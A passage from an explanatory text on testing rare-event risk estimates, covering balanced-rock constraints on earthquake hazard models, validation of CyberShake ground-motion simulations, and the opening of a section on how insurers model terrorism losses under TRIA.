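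I think they are right that testing is possible, but how much a test can show depends on how wide the logic tree is. A tree whose branches ranged from 1 to 60 percent would be consistent with almost any result and of little use to an engineer. Marzocchi (2026) has since argued that forecasters must quantify all their uncertainties before anyone can meaningfully evaluate their forecasts. A narrow tree is easier to refute, and the Tohoku mapmakers' assumptions were too narrow.

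Stein and colleagues also asked for maps to be compared with simple alternatives, such as one with the same hazard everywhere. When researchers did this for Japan, uniform and randomised maps beat the published ones on the most common measure, according to innovations-report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps*. That measure compares the share of all sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level with the share where it was expected to. It doesn't assess whether a map identifies which places are more dangerous, which is a large part of a map's purpose.

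Stein himself has become more confident in the maps. He co-authored the 2018 simulations and the 2024 study of historical intensities. After the 2024 study, Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024) reported his view that there seemed to be "no fundamental problem" with the maps, although some would still be too high and others too low.

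His confidence does not extend easily to the levels of shaking that engineers use for nuclear plants and large dams. The 143 Italian stations recorded a total of roughly 6,000 station-years, so we would expect about 0.6 exceedances if a 10,000-year map were correct. If the true return period were 3,000 years, there would still be at least a 1 in 7 chance of seeing none. Evidence about shaking that rare has to come from much older records, such as standing boulders that strong earthquakes would have toppled.

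## What do balanced rocks that never fell say about past earthquakes?

In parts of California and Nevada, large boulders stand on bases so narrow that a strong earthquake would knock them over. If one has stood for 20,000 years, the ground beneath it has probably not shaken very hard in that time.

James Brune, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, began studying balanced rocks in 1991. He had noticed several while looking for places to put seismometers near Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site of a nuclear waste repository. According to *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks* (American Scientist, 2007), which Brune wrote with colleagues, he then heard a talk about desert varnish, a dark coating that shows a rock has been in the open for thousands of years. The balanced rocks had this coating.

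Brune's group later found dozens of balanced rocks near Palmdale, California, 18 kilometres from the San Andreas fault, where an earthquake of about magnitude 8 struck in 1857. If such earthquakes happen every 200 years, a rock that has stood for 10,000 years has survived about 50 of them. If each one had a 1 in 10 chance of toppling the rock, its chance of surviving all 50 would be only 0.5 percent. For the rock to have an even chance of surviving them all, each earthquake's chance of toppling it could be little more than 1 in 100. US hazard maps often implied stronger shaking near major faults than this limit allows.

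### When did the rock become fragile?

The relevant age of a balanced rock is how long it has had its present shape and footing. Geologists estimate this from beryllium-10, a rare isotope that cosmic rays produce in quartz. An unshielded surface near sea level gains about four beryllium-10 atoms per gram of quartz each year, while a surface behind a metre of rock gains very few. The number of atoms therefore shows roughly how long the surface has been exposed.

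Granite boulders are hard to date because they form underground, where water rots the surrounding rock, and emerge as the soil erodes. A boulder's top may be exposed for thousands of years while soil still supports its base. Balco, Purvance and Rood (2011), in *Exposure dating of precariously balanced rocks*, explain that the date needed is when the contact between the boulder and its pedestal emerged. Their method combines samples from several heights with a model of how the soil eroded. *Dating previously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada* (1998) used two other techniques to set minimum and maximum ages, and concluded that all the rocks it covered were more than 10,500 years old.

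### How much shaking would topple it?

A boulder falls when its centre of mass moves past the edge on which it is tipping. Let α be the angle between the vertical and a line from that edge to the centre of mass. A steady sideways acceleration tips the boulder if it exceeds g tan α, which is 0.18 g when α is 10 degrees. Earthquake shaking keeps reversing direction, so toppling takes about 30 percent more on average, or 0.23 g.

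That threshold is only a rough guide, because the length of each push matters as well as its strength. A violent jolt that reverses at once may only rock the boulder, while a weaker, longer push can tip it over. A boulder that falls in one simulated earthquake can even survive a scaled-up version of the same earthquake. Researchers therefore estimate a fragility curve, which gives the probability of toppling at each level of shaking.

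Matthew Purvance, one of Brune's co-authors, simulated dozens of blocks in more than 1,000 artificial earthquakes, and the group checked the results on a shake table. Three granite boulders fell more readily than the simulations predicted, because bumps on their undersides made them start rocking more easily. The group corrected for this by using the distance between the bumps instead of the boulder's full width. To find the bumps under a boulder in the field, the researchers move it slightly with cables or hydraulic pistons and measure its resistance.

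Newer work replaces the fitted equations with software that simulates a rock's motion directly. *Validating Physics-engine Simulations of Precariously Balanced Rocks for Hazards Applications* compares such a simulation with 312 shake-table tests of five concrete blocks. The simulation correctly predicted whether the block would fall in 75 percent of the tests. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the direction of the errors. If the software topples blocks too easily, a standing rock will seem to rule out more shaking than it does.

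### From a standing rock to a probability

Two curves are needed to test a hazard model against a rock. The hazard curve λ(a) gives the annual frequency of shaking stronger than a, and the fragility curve P(fall | a) gives the chance that shaking of strength a topples the rock. Together they give the rate at which the rock should fall,

γ = ∫ P(fall | a) |dλ/da| da,

where |dλ/da| da is the annual frequency of shaking between a and a + da. If the rock has been fragile for T years, the chance that it is still standing is

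S = e^(−γT).

The table applies this to a rock that has been fragile for 20,000 years, using two hazard models, one of which predicts much more strong shaking than the other. For each model, it shows the expected number of times each level of shaking occurred in that period, and the expected number of times the rock would have fallen if someone had stood it up again after every fall.

| Shaking | Chance that the rock falls | High model: episodes | High model: falls | Low model: episodes | Low model: falls |
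|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 5% | 20 | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 g | 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 g | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 1 |

The rock's chance of survival is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent, under the high model and e^(−1), or 37 percent, under the low one. An analyst who gave the two models equal weight beforehand should now give the high model 1.8/(1.8 + 37), or about 5 percent, and the low model 95 percent. A century without strong shaking would hardly have changed her initial weights.

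### Seven rocks near a nuclear plant

Rood, Rood and colleagues used this method at Double Rock, on the California coast near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2020). They adapted it from work at Yucca Mountain, where the hazard model had been very uncertain. The middle 90 percent of its estimates for shaking expected once in 10,000 years ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 g.

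The rocks at Double Rock are slabs of chert on old sea stacks, which became fragile when neighbouring blocks fell away. The team dated 31 samples from the surfaces around seven rocks and got ages from 17,000 to 95,000 years. The six samples in the youngest cluster averaged 21,000 years, give or take 2,400, and the team took this as the age at which all seven rocks reached their present shape. It also tested the assumptions behind the dates. For example, chert from the modern shoreline contained only about 7 percent as much beryllium-10 as the older samples, so the rocks had started with very little.

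The most fragile rock weighs about 10 tons. The older, simpler method gives it a toppling threshold of 0.23 g, but the full calculation found that shaking of 0.45 g would topple it half the time. The older method would therefore have exaggerated what the rock's survival shows about past earthquakes.

The team drew 20,000 hazard curves from the logic tree of the site's hazard model. It rejected every curve that gave the rock less than a 5 percent chance of surviving for 21,000 years. This is the rule of three again, since a curve fails if it implies more than three expected falls in that time, or more than one every 7,000 years. The table compares the shaking expected once in 10,000 years before and after the rejections.

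| | Original model | After rejecting curves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 1.02 g | 0.74 g |
| Range of the middle 90 percent | 0.47 to 1.51 g | 0.44 to 0.97 g |

The mean fell by 27 percent and the range became 49 percent narrower. Most of the narrowing came from the top of the range, because a standing rock can only count against models that predict too much shaking. The size of the reduction is uncertain. When the researchers varied the rock's age and fragility within plausible limits, the mean fell by between 8 and 51 percent, and fragility affected the result much more than age.

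The 5 percent cutoff is also crude, because it discards a model that gives the rock a 4 percent chance of survival but keeps full weight on one that gives it 6 percent. Even the revised mean curve implies about two episodes of shaking above 0.74 g in 21,000 years, either of which would probably have toppled the rock. Judged by this rock alone, the revised estimate may still be too high.

Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant, was the study's main funder, and three of the researchers worked for it. The company has an interest in a lower hazard estimate, and this kind of evidence can only lower it. That is a good reason for an independent researcher to repeat the fragility calculation, though it does not make the result wrong, and the team published its data.

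### Five rocks near the San Andreas fault

A second study, *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis* (Rood, Stafford and Rood, 2024), produced a much larger change. It examined five granite rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 kilometres from the section of the fault closest to Los Angeles. The rocks have survived about 50,000 years of earthquakes, according to Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault*.

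Instead of using a cutoff, the researchers reweighted the hazard curves with Bayes' theorem, using the probability that all five rocks would survive. Multiplying the five separate probabilities would understate that probability, because the same earthquakes shook all the rocks. If each rock has a 37 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all five survive is between 0.7 percent, the result of multiplying, and 37 percent, the result if the rocks always fell together.

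The mean estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years fell by 65 percent, and the range of the middle 90 percent of estimates shrank by 72 percent. Press coverage applied the first figure to a single earthquake. Cano Bordajandi wrote in *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* that a once-in-10,000-years earthquake would shake the ground 65 percent less violently than scientists had thought. But the estimate combines how often earthquakes happen with how strongly each one shakes the site. The rocks could be standing because large earthquakes are rarer than the model assumed, in which case the next one could be as violent as scientists had thought.

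A change of 65 percent may also mean that every curve in the logic tree is too high, which Marzocchi and Jordan would call an ontological error. Most of the weight would then fall on the lowest curves, and the range would look narrow even though the true hazard lay below it. Mark Petersen, who leads work on the national hazard model at the US Geological Survey, called the rocks good data but thought it was too early to include them in the national maps.

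### Which assumption is wrong?

A rock can show that a hazard curve is too high without showing which assumption is wrong. Suppose a logic tree has two estimates of how fast a fault slips and two models of how hard its earthquakes shake the site, all weighted equally. The faster slip rate makes earthquakes four times as frequent, and the model with stronger shaking makes each one four times as likely to topple the rock.

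| Slip rate | Ground-motion model | Expected falls | Chance of survival | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weak | 0.5 | 61% | 25% | 69% |
| Slow | Strong | 2 | 14% | 25% | 15% |
| Fast | Weak | 2 | 14% | 25% | 15% |
| Fast | Strong | 8 | 0.03% | 25% | less than 0.1% |

The weights on fast slip and strong shaking both fall from 50 to 15 percent. The rock's survival rules out the combination of the two, but it is consistent with either a fast fault with weak shaking or a slow fault with strong shaking. Telling these apart would require digging trenches across the fault or recording more earthquakes.

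Neither study traced the problem to a specific assumption. In 2020 the team rejected whole hazard curves and left later work to determine which branches had produced them. At Lovejoy Buttes the researchers concluded that both the earthquake sources and the ground-motion models needed another look.

*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA* (2023) compared several ground-motion models with 20 balanced rocks and found that none was consistent with all of them. It then removed the model that conflicted with the most rocks, I14. This reduced the mean estimate of the shaking expected once in 2,475 years by only 2 to 7 percent, and the range of estimates by 10 to 36 percent. Removing I14 was reasonable, but each remaining model also conflicted with at least one rock. Those models might share an error, the assumed earthquake rate might be too high, or the estimated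 ages and fragilities of some rocks might be wrong.

### The rocks that fell

The most serious objection to these studies is survivorship bias. Researchers study rocks that are still standing, and a rock that an earthquake toppled 5,000 years ago now looks like any other boulder.

In the earlier example, a standing rock cut the weight on the high model from 50 to 5 percent. A fallen rock would have raised it only to 61 percent, since the chance of a fall was 98 percent under the high model and 63 percent under the low one. The two revisions cancel on average because the rock is much more likely to fall than to stand. An analyst who counts only the rocks that stood will lower the hazard estimate every time, even if the original model was right.

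Bias also arises when researchers choose the best survivor from a large group. Suppose an outcrop once had 100 rocks like the one in the example, and each falls or stands independently of the others in any given episode of shaking. The chance that at least one is still standing is then about 28 percent under the high model and 90 percent under the low one, so finding a standing rock there should reduce the weight on the high model only to about 24 percent.

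This weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. Very strong shaking topples every fragile rock at once, so a larger starting group cannot fully explain a survivor. Under the high model, there is a 63 percent chance that shaking will exceed 0.6 g at least once in 20,000 years, and no rock in the example would survive that.

Surveying whole groups of rocks would help more. At Double Rock, the researchers searched the outcrops, chose the seven best rocks, and used the most fragile one to reject curves. They argued that its age and shape were as well established as those of the others. They also dated a fallen block to 49,000 years ago, so researchers can sometimes date falls too, although blocks can fall without an earthquake.

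Better mapping could make such surveys routine. Chen, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Statistical Analysis of Precariously Balanced Rocks at Centennial Bluff, CA*, set out to map the rocks across an outcrop near the Nevada border with drones. Many of the rocks had survived strong shaking from a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in 2021, which gives researchers a rare chance to check fragility curves against a real earthquake. Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Mapping and Physics-Engine-Based Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, still list two main obstacles, measuring the shapes and contacts of many rocks and calculating their fragility quickly enough.

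### Wrong ages and special sites

An error in the age can weaken the conclusion without reversing it. If soil had supported the example rock for half of the 20,000 years, the expected number of falls would be 2 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1, and the weight on the high model would drop from 50 percent to 18 percent instead of 5 percent.

A subtler problem is that an earthquake may have made the rock fragile in the first place. Rood and colleagues thought it likely that no earthquake in the past 17,000 years had been strong enough to shake blocks loose at Double Rock. They thought one may have done so about 21,000 years ago, though a change in climate could also explain the pattern. If an earthquake did create the present shapes, the quiet period starts just after it, and leaving that earthquake out of the calculation underestimates the hazard at the site.

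A rock is also evidence about only one place. Some sites always shake less because of the rock beneath them or the path the waves take, but most hazard models treat differences between sites as chance, as though a site that shook weakly in one earthquake might shake strongly in the next. A boulder at a site that always shakes less could survive even if the model were right on average. For this reason, Rood and colleagues tested a model built for their site and did not think it made sense to test an ordinary model this way. Their rocks stand on hard ground, while much of Los Angeles lies on soft sediment, which amplifies shaking.

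Rocks that never fell in one place can be evidence of greater risk elsewhere. EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* describes 36 boulders still standing within 10 kilometres of both the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults, although hazard maps implied that they should have fallen. Lisa Grant Ludwig and her colleagues suggested that the two faults interact, so that an earthquake can pass from one to the other. This might reduce the shaking near the boulders, but one earthquake could then affect people along both faults.

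Researchers have applied the same reasoning to other fragile features, including unbroken rock pillars near California's Garlock fault and unstable landforms in New Zealand. Tall, thin stalagmites in caves can also set a limit on past shaking, because stronger shaking would have snapped them. Scientists can date a stalagmite from the decay of uranium in it and estimate its strength from its shape and material. But stalagmites keep growing, so one may have become fragile only recently. Shaking deep in a cave is also usually weaker than at the surface.

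### Can rocks show that a hazard estimate is too low?

The formula for survival always favours the model with less shaking, so a standing rock can never raise an estimate of shaking. Missing rocks can raise it if there is good reason to expect rocks there. Balanced rocks usually become scarcer close to active faults, which suggests that earthquakes remove them. In *Precarious-Rock Constraints on Ground Motion from Historic and Recent Earthquakes*, Brune (2002) noticed that they were also missing from an area between two known faults in northwestern San Diego and southwestern Orange counties, where he expected to find them. He suggested that earthquakes on unrecognised faults might have knocked them down. Other geologists had already proposed buried faults in the area.

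The absence of balanced rocks is weaker evidence about past shaking than their survival, because the local rock may never have formed them or people may have pushed them over. Comparing the site with one that has similar rock but few earthquakes makes the evidence stronger. SCEC funded such a comparison between Lovejoy Buttes and Granite Pediment, a seismically quiet part of the Mojave Desert.

If a hazard estimate is too high, the owner of a plant or dam may spend money on strength the structure doesn't need. If researchers lower the estimate because they overlooked the fallen rocks or misjudged a boulder's footing, the structure may be too weak. The case for lowering the estimate is much stronger when several rocks at different sites give consistent results and their fragility has been tested against real shaking. *Ground Motion Prediction Constraints and Hazard Curve Evaluation in Southern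 California* (Biasi, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the rocks studied were consistent with the shaking expected once in 475 years, but often not with the shaking expected once in 2,475 years. These results therefore give little reason to relax the building codes that use the 475-year level.

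## Can simulated earthquakes stand in for missing recordings?

An engineer designing a tower 5 kilometres from a major fault needs to know how the ground there will move in a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. Few instruments have recorded large earthquakes at such close range, so ground-motion equations have to extrapolate. *Modeling of Ground-motion Amplitude Saturation at Large Magnitudes and Short Distances* notes that these sparsely recorded conditions usually determine the hazard near active faults. Seismologists have tried to fill the gap by simulating such earthquakes on supercomputers.

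The main database behind the equations now holds 175,244 recordings from 7,304 earthquakes in eight regions, according to *Summary of the NGA-West3 Project Database* (Buckreis, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). But most of the recordings come from earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 5 and from instruments more than 80 kilometres away, and only 260 reach 0.5 g.

NGA-West3 had about 210 recordings made within 10 kilometres of earthquakes above magnitude 6.5, up from about 130 in the previous database, NGA-West2. These totals are inferred from *Extracting and Characterizing Near-Fault Effects from Strong Motion Observations* (Lavrentiadis, Carey and colleagues, 2026), which processed 46 recordings made that close to two Taiwanese earthquakes in 2022 and compared them with the number in each database. The 46 recordings equalled 22 percent of the number NGA-West3 already had. The recordings that matter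 most for sites near faults increased by about 60 percent between the two databases, while the whole database grew more than eightfold, according to *An Overview of NGA-West3 Research Program*. Even these recordings are incomplete, because standard processing filters out slow movements and can erase the strong pulses and permanent shifts of the ground that occur close to a fault.

### From a slipping fault to a hazard curve

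SCEC, the California earthquake research centre, has built a platform called CyberShake that calculates earthquake hazard by simulating the shaking instead of using ground-motion equations. It takes a list of possible fault ruptures and their annual frequencies from a published California earthquake forecast. For each rupture, a rupture generator creates dozens of versions that differ in where they start and how much each part of the fault slips. The generator follows rules about how ruptures spread rather than calculating their course from the forces on the fault.

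The team also needs a three-dimensional model of the ground, a grid that gives the speed of seismic waves at each point. Waves travel slowly through soft sediment, so basins like the one under Los Angeles trap them and amplify the shaking.

A supercomputer then calculates how waves cross the grid. Simulating every version of every rupture separately would take far too much computing, so the team uses reciprocity, a symmetry in the physics of waves. A push at a fault moves the ground at the site just as the same push at the site would move the ground at the fault. The team can therefore send waves outward from the site, store the resulting motion along every fault, and combine it with each rupture afterwards. This takes one set of wave calculations per site instead of hundreds of thousands.

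These calculations stop at 1 hertz, or one cycle per second. The computing required rises with the fourth power of the frequency, according to SCEC (2022), because the grid must be finer in all three dimensions and the time steps shorter. Reaching 10 hertz would take about 10,000 times as much computing, as well as physics that the model lacks. Above 1 hertz the team adds random signals whose strength follows simple formulas. *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations* (Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki, 2026) leaves out these signals because they do not capture the effects of local geology. A ten-storey building sways roughly once a second, so the physics-based simulations are most useful for tall buildings and long bridges, and much less useful for houses or stiff reactor equipment.

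Finally, the analyst counts how many versions of each rupture produce shaking above a given level at the site. If a rupture happens once in 500 years and 21 of its 84 versions exceed 0.3 g, it contributes 0.002 × 21/84 = 0.0005 exceedances a year. Adding up the contributions of all the ruptures gives one point on the hazard curve, as in an ordinary PSHA. Both methods take the earthquake frequencies as given, so simulation can correct only the shaking part of a hazard model.

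The southern California version, Study 22.12, covers 335 sites and 9,283 ruptures, with an average of 84 versions of each rupture. It produced more than 200 million simulated recordings and took about 97 days of supercomputer time. That is over a thousand times the size of NGA-West3, but all the simulated recordings depend on the same rupture generator and ground model. Running more simulations reduces random error but not an error they all share. Such an error could be large. In *Broadband simulations for Mw 7.8 southern san andreas earthquakes* (2008), raising the average rupture speed from 84 to 96 percent of the shear-wave speed changed the peak ground velocity at some sites by more than a factor of two.

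### Where CyberShake and the equations disagree

The latest published version, Study 24.8, covers 315 sites around San Francisco Bay. Callaghan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberShake Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Model for Northern California*, report slightly lower hazard overall than the NGA-West2 equations give. Their estimates are lower around the bay and close to faults, but higher near sedimentary basins for structures that sway slowly.

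They attribute the low values around the bay mainly to the model's minimum shear-wave speed of 400 metres per second. Shear waves travel much more slowly than that in the soft mud at the edge of the bay, so this difference is probably a defect of the simulation. The basin result is more believable, because the equations describe a basin mainly by its depth, and *Basin Effects From 3D Simulations in Southern California* found differences between the Ventura and Los Angeles basins that depth alone could not explain. The lower hazard near faults at least agrees in direction with the evidence from balanced rocks in southern California.

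A year earlier, Meng, Graves and Callaghan (2025) had found in *Validation of two new CyberShake studies in California* that, for structures that take 2 seconds to sway back and forth, typical shaking in Study 24.8 was significantly stronger than the equations predict. They traced this largely to directivity, the build-up of waves ahead of a rupture that is moving towards a site. Hazard can still be lower when typical shaking is stronger, because it also depends on how much the shaking varies. The simulated sites differed from one another much less than real ones do, because the ground model lacks fine detail near the surface.

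The simulated results are also still changing. In *CyberShake hazard with the MUSCAL velocity model*, Callaghan, Meng and colleagues (2026) replaced the ground model and found moderate changes in hazard that varied from site to site. They plan the next large study for 2027.

### Scoring simulations against real earthquakes

*The SCEC Broadband Platform Validation Exercise* (Goulet, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2015) describes a side-by-side test of several simulation methods on SCEC's Broadband Platform software. An independent operator ran every method so that others could reproduce the results. For each earthquake, each method had to simulate 50 random ruptures and use their average. Reconstructing the actual rupture from the recordings instead would have meant checking the simulations against data that had helped produce them.

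The first part of the exercise used 12 earthquakes between magnitudes 4.6 and 7.2, seven of them in California, with up to 40 recording stations each. A seven-member panel graded the results in Dreger, Beroza and colleagues, in *Validation of the SCEC Broadband Platform V14.3 Simulation Methods*. For each earthquake, and each band of distances and building periods, the score was

score = ½ |mean of ln(recorded/simulated)| + ½ mean of |ln(recorded/simulated)|.

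A method passed if it scored below 0.35 and failed if it scored above about 0.7. If it predicted half the recorded shaking everywhere, both terms would equal ½ × 0.69, giving a score of 0.69, at the edge of failure. If it was too low by a factor of two at half the stations and too high by a factor of two at the others, the errors would cancel in the first term, making it zero, and the score would be 0.347, which just passes. The panel called its thresholds subjective, and a method can pass despite large errors at every station if those errors cancel on average.

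The table gives the combined results for four methods.

| Distance from the rupture | Did not fail | Passed | At least as good as the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 km | 62% | 34% | 51% |
| 5 to 20 km | 90% | 46% | 41% |
| 20 to 70 km | 80% | 37% | 48% |
| Over 70 km | 74% | 35% | 58% |

The simulations did worst within 5 kilometres, where people most want to use them, but the scores there are less reliable because there are few recordings. The equations did no better at that distance, so this result is a poor reason to go back to them.

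The simulations were much less accurate than the equations for periods above 3 seconds. Dreger and colleagues found this notable because modelling the physics should help most with slow waves. The best simulation method at those periods was EXSIM, which generates shaking statistically, without a detailed wave calculation. The simulations may have done poorly because all the methods in this exercise used simple ground models made of flat layers. CyberShake's three-dimensional model might do better. For the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, Callaghan and colleagues found less bias with it than with either the equations or a layered model.

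In the second part of the exercise, the panel compared the simulations with the equations at magnitudes 5.5, 6.2 and 6.6 and distances of 20 and 50 kilometres. The middle simulated value had to be within a factor of about 1.46 of the equations' value at every period up to 3 seconds. Goulet and colleagues chose these cases because they have many recordings, so the equations are a reasonable substitute for data.

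The panel concluded that the four methods gave acceptable estimates of median shaking for magnitudes 5.4 to 7.2 and periods up to 3 seconds, in California and similar regions. It did not consider them adequately validated for stable regions such as eastern North America.

### Does a pass at magnitude 6 count at magnitude 8?

Goulet and colleagues acknowledged that they tested the methods where data exist, but that people intend to use them for larger magnitudes and shorter distances. The argument for this use is that seismic waves obey the same physical laws in every earthquake, so a simulation has a better basis for extrapolating than a curve fitted to past recordings.

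That argument is persuasive for the waves but much less so for the rupture. The generator's rules come from experience with smaller earthquakes, and a magnitude 8 releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.2. Dreger and colleagues thought formal validation was not yet possible above magnitude 8. They listed several things that modellers would need to understand better first, including how often large ruptures travel faster than their own shear waves. Only one of the 12 test earthquakes, Landers in 1992, was above magnitude 7, and it was one of three that caused problems for every method. The equations' predictions for Landers were also inaccurate, so some of the error probably arose because the earthquake was unusual.

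The exercise also tested only median shaking, so a simulation could pass and still have the wrong scatter, which strongly affects the chance of rare shaking. In the earlier PSHA example, the nearby magnitude 6 earthquake had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.3 g. If its shaking scattered by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.75 around the same median, that chance would fall to 1.2 percent, cutting the earthquake's contribution to the hazard by about three quarters.

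*From Simulation to Validation* (Meng, Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of CyberShake that use seven historical earthquakes in California. The February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye offer a better test of extrapolation. NGA-West3 now includes recordings of them over a wide range of distances, and *An Overview of NGA-West3 Research Program* describes these conditions as critical for the hazard in coastal California. A method finalized before 2023 could not have been tuned to those recordings.

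### Test data that modellers have already used

Modellers in the Broadband Platform exercise could adjust their parameters for each region before the final evaluation. They saw how their methods scored, and two of the four methods changed significantly between the 2013 and 2014 versions. Any improvement may therefore partly reflect a closer fit to these particular earthquakes.

Suppose a modeller uses ordinary least squares to fit two parameters to the average shaking in each of seven earthquakes, and the remaining differences are due to chance. The expected squared error on new earthquakes of the same kind is then (1 + 2/7)/(1 − 2/7), or 1.8, times the error on the original seven. Recording each earthquake at 40 stations barely helps, because an unusually energetic earthquake raises the shaking at all of them.

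The modellers had to apply one set of rules to a whole region and could not adjust them for each earthquake, which reduced the risk of overfitting. But only earthquakes not used in the exercise can show how much of the fit carries over. Goulet and colleagues listed 13 for later exercises, including two above magnitude 7.5 in 1999, one in Türkiye and one in Taiwan. Loma Prieta was among the original 12, and CyberShake's rupture generator comes from one of the methods in the exercise, so CyberShake's good result on that earthquake is a fair test of the new ground model but a weaker test of the generator.

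A more obvious way to lose an independent test is to choose the simulation that best matches the recordings. Meng and colleagues' 2026 presentation shows both CyberShake's best version of each historical earthquake and the average of 64 versions. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of matching the recordings by luck, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 64 matched. The average is the result to trust, because nobody can pick the best version before an earthquake happens.

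Agreement with the equations can be misleading too. Earlier CyberShake studies gave stronger median shaking than the NGA-West2 equations. The team then changed the rupture generator and the ground model to make the results more realistic, and Study 22.12 agreed well with the equations. In 2025, Meng and colleagues took this agreement as support for the changes. It is good support at moderate magnitudes, but near magnitude 8 the equations are extrapolations too, so they and the simulations can both be wrong even when they agree.

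*CyberShake Study 22.12*, SCEC's working notes on the project, describes a version of the generator that produced up to 5.1 g at a period of 3 seconds at a Los Angeles-area site in a simulated magnitude 8.45 earthquake on the San Andreas fault. That value was probably wrong, but NGA-West3 contains no earthquake above magnitude 7.9, so no recording could confirm this. The team switched to a version that usually produces less short-period energy. Compared with the previous study, the average shaking with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years still rose by 16 percent at 2 seconds, and it fell by 12 percent at 10 seconds. The notes also mention a coding bug that left one rupture setting at 1.6 when the team had meant to use 2.3. Comparison with recordings might never have exposed this verification failure.

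Future comparisons may be even less independent. Researchers working on the NGA-West3 equations have run simulations to help decide how shaking levels off close to large earthquakes. If simulations shape that part of the equations, modellers cannot use it to validate simulations.

### How far official maps rely on simulations

The US Geological Survey's 2023 national hazard model makes limited use of simulations. *Basin effects from 3D simulated ground motions* describes how researchers used CyberShake to estimate how much deep sediment in Los Angeles amplifies shaking at periods of 2 seconds or more. The hazard model uses these estimates to adjust the NGA-West2 equations, which still supply the basic level of shaking. This follows the Broadband Platform panel's advice to take relative effects from simulations and apply them to a baseline that does not come from simulations alone.

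*Basin Effects From 3D Simulations in Southern California* found only minor differences in hazard between the simulated basin factors and those fitted to recordings. This is reassuring about CyberShake's basins, and it also means that an error in them would have a limited effect on the hazard map.

Hazard estimates for Seattle rely more heavily on simulation. *Subduction Ground Motion Models for Cascadia* (2024) explains that the national model adjusts the city's long-period basin factors using simulations of a magnitude 9 earthquake on the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific coast. The last earthquake of that size there was in 1700, so there are no recordings to check the simulated factors against. American building codes base their design shaking on editions of the national model, so an error in those factors could eventually affect the design of Seattle's tall buildings.

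## How do insurers model terrorism, and which parts can they check?

Terrorism modellers have as little direct evidence about catastrophes as seismologists do, and their estimates must also allow for attackers who change their plans when a building gets better protection.

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism, so insurers had little need for such estimates, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. After the attacks this cover all but disappeared, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). According to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026), the law obliges commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, but customers need not buy it. If the Treasury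 Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses pass a threshold, the government pays part of them. Insurers therefore have to set a price for terrorism cover even if they have little trust in the estimate it is based on.

*Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified attack has triggered the programme, so the government has never paid a claim. The programme has run for almost 24 years, a period that includes the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. By the rule of three, that record shows only that attacks leading to a claim probably happen less than once every 8 years on average.

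The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, according to APPA (2026), a trade group for publicly owned utilities. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September. The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so Congress must compromise or adopt one of them. Congress had not announced an agreement by early October.

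### From a target list to an insured loss

Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of three vendors that came to sell terrorism models, released the first commercial one in 2002. In 2006, well over 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers were using it, according to *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, an RMS executive's testimony to Congress (Ulrich, 2006).

The model starts with a list of possible targets across the country and a set of attack types, from the conventional attacks that terrorists have often carried out to attacks with unconventional weapons. Analysts estimate how likely attackers are to choose each combination of target and attack type, given their goals and how hard the attack would be to organise. They then estimate how many attacks people will attempt each year and what share the police and intelligence services will stop. For the rest, the software calculates the damage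 and casualties, and then how much of the loss the insurer's policies cover.

The frequency of a successful attack of one type on one target is therefore

f = N × s × m × (1 − q),

where N is the number of attempts a year, s is the share aimed at the target, m is the share that use that type of attack, and q is the chance that the authorities stop it.

Suppose an insurer covers many buildings in one downtown. Attackers attempt one major attack a year nationwide, and a quarter of these attempts target this downtown. These figures and the others in the table are invented, except for the chances of escaping interception, which are RMS estimates for plots with one, four and ten members.

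| Attack | Share of attempts | Chance of escaping interception | Successful attacks on the downtown | Insurer's loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 74% | 1 in 7 years | $1 million | $148,000 |
| Medium | 18% | 30% | 1 in 74 years | $50 million | $675,000 |
| Large | 2% | 5% | 1 in 4,000 years | $2 billion | $500,000 |
| Total | | | | | $1,323,000 |

The insurer would need to collect about $1.3 million a year for this downtown, before expenses and profit. A different kind of evidence supports each number used to calculate that total.

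| Part of the model | What analysts can compare it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | Policy records and past claims | Few claims from large attacks |
| Damage | Past explosions and engineering tests | Larger or unfamiliar attacks |
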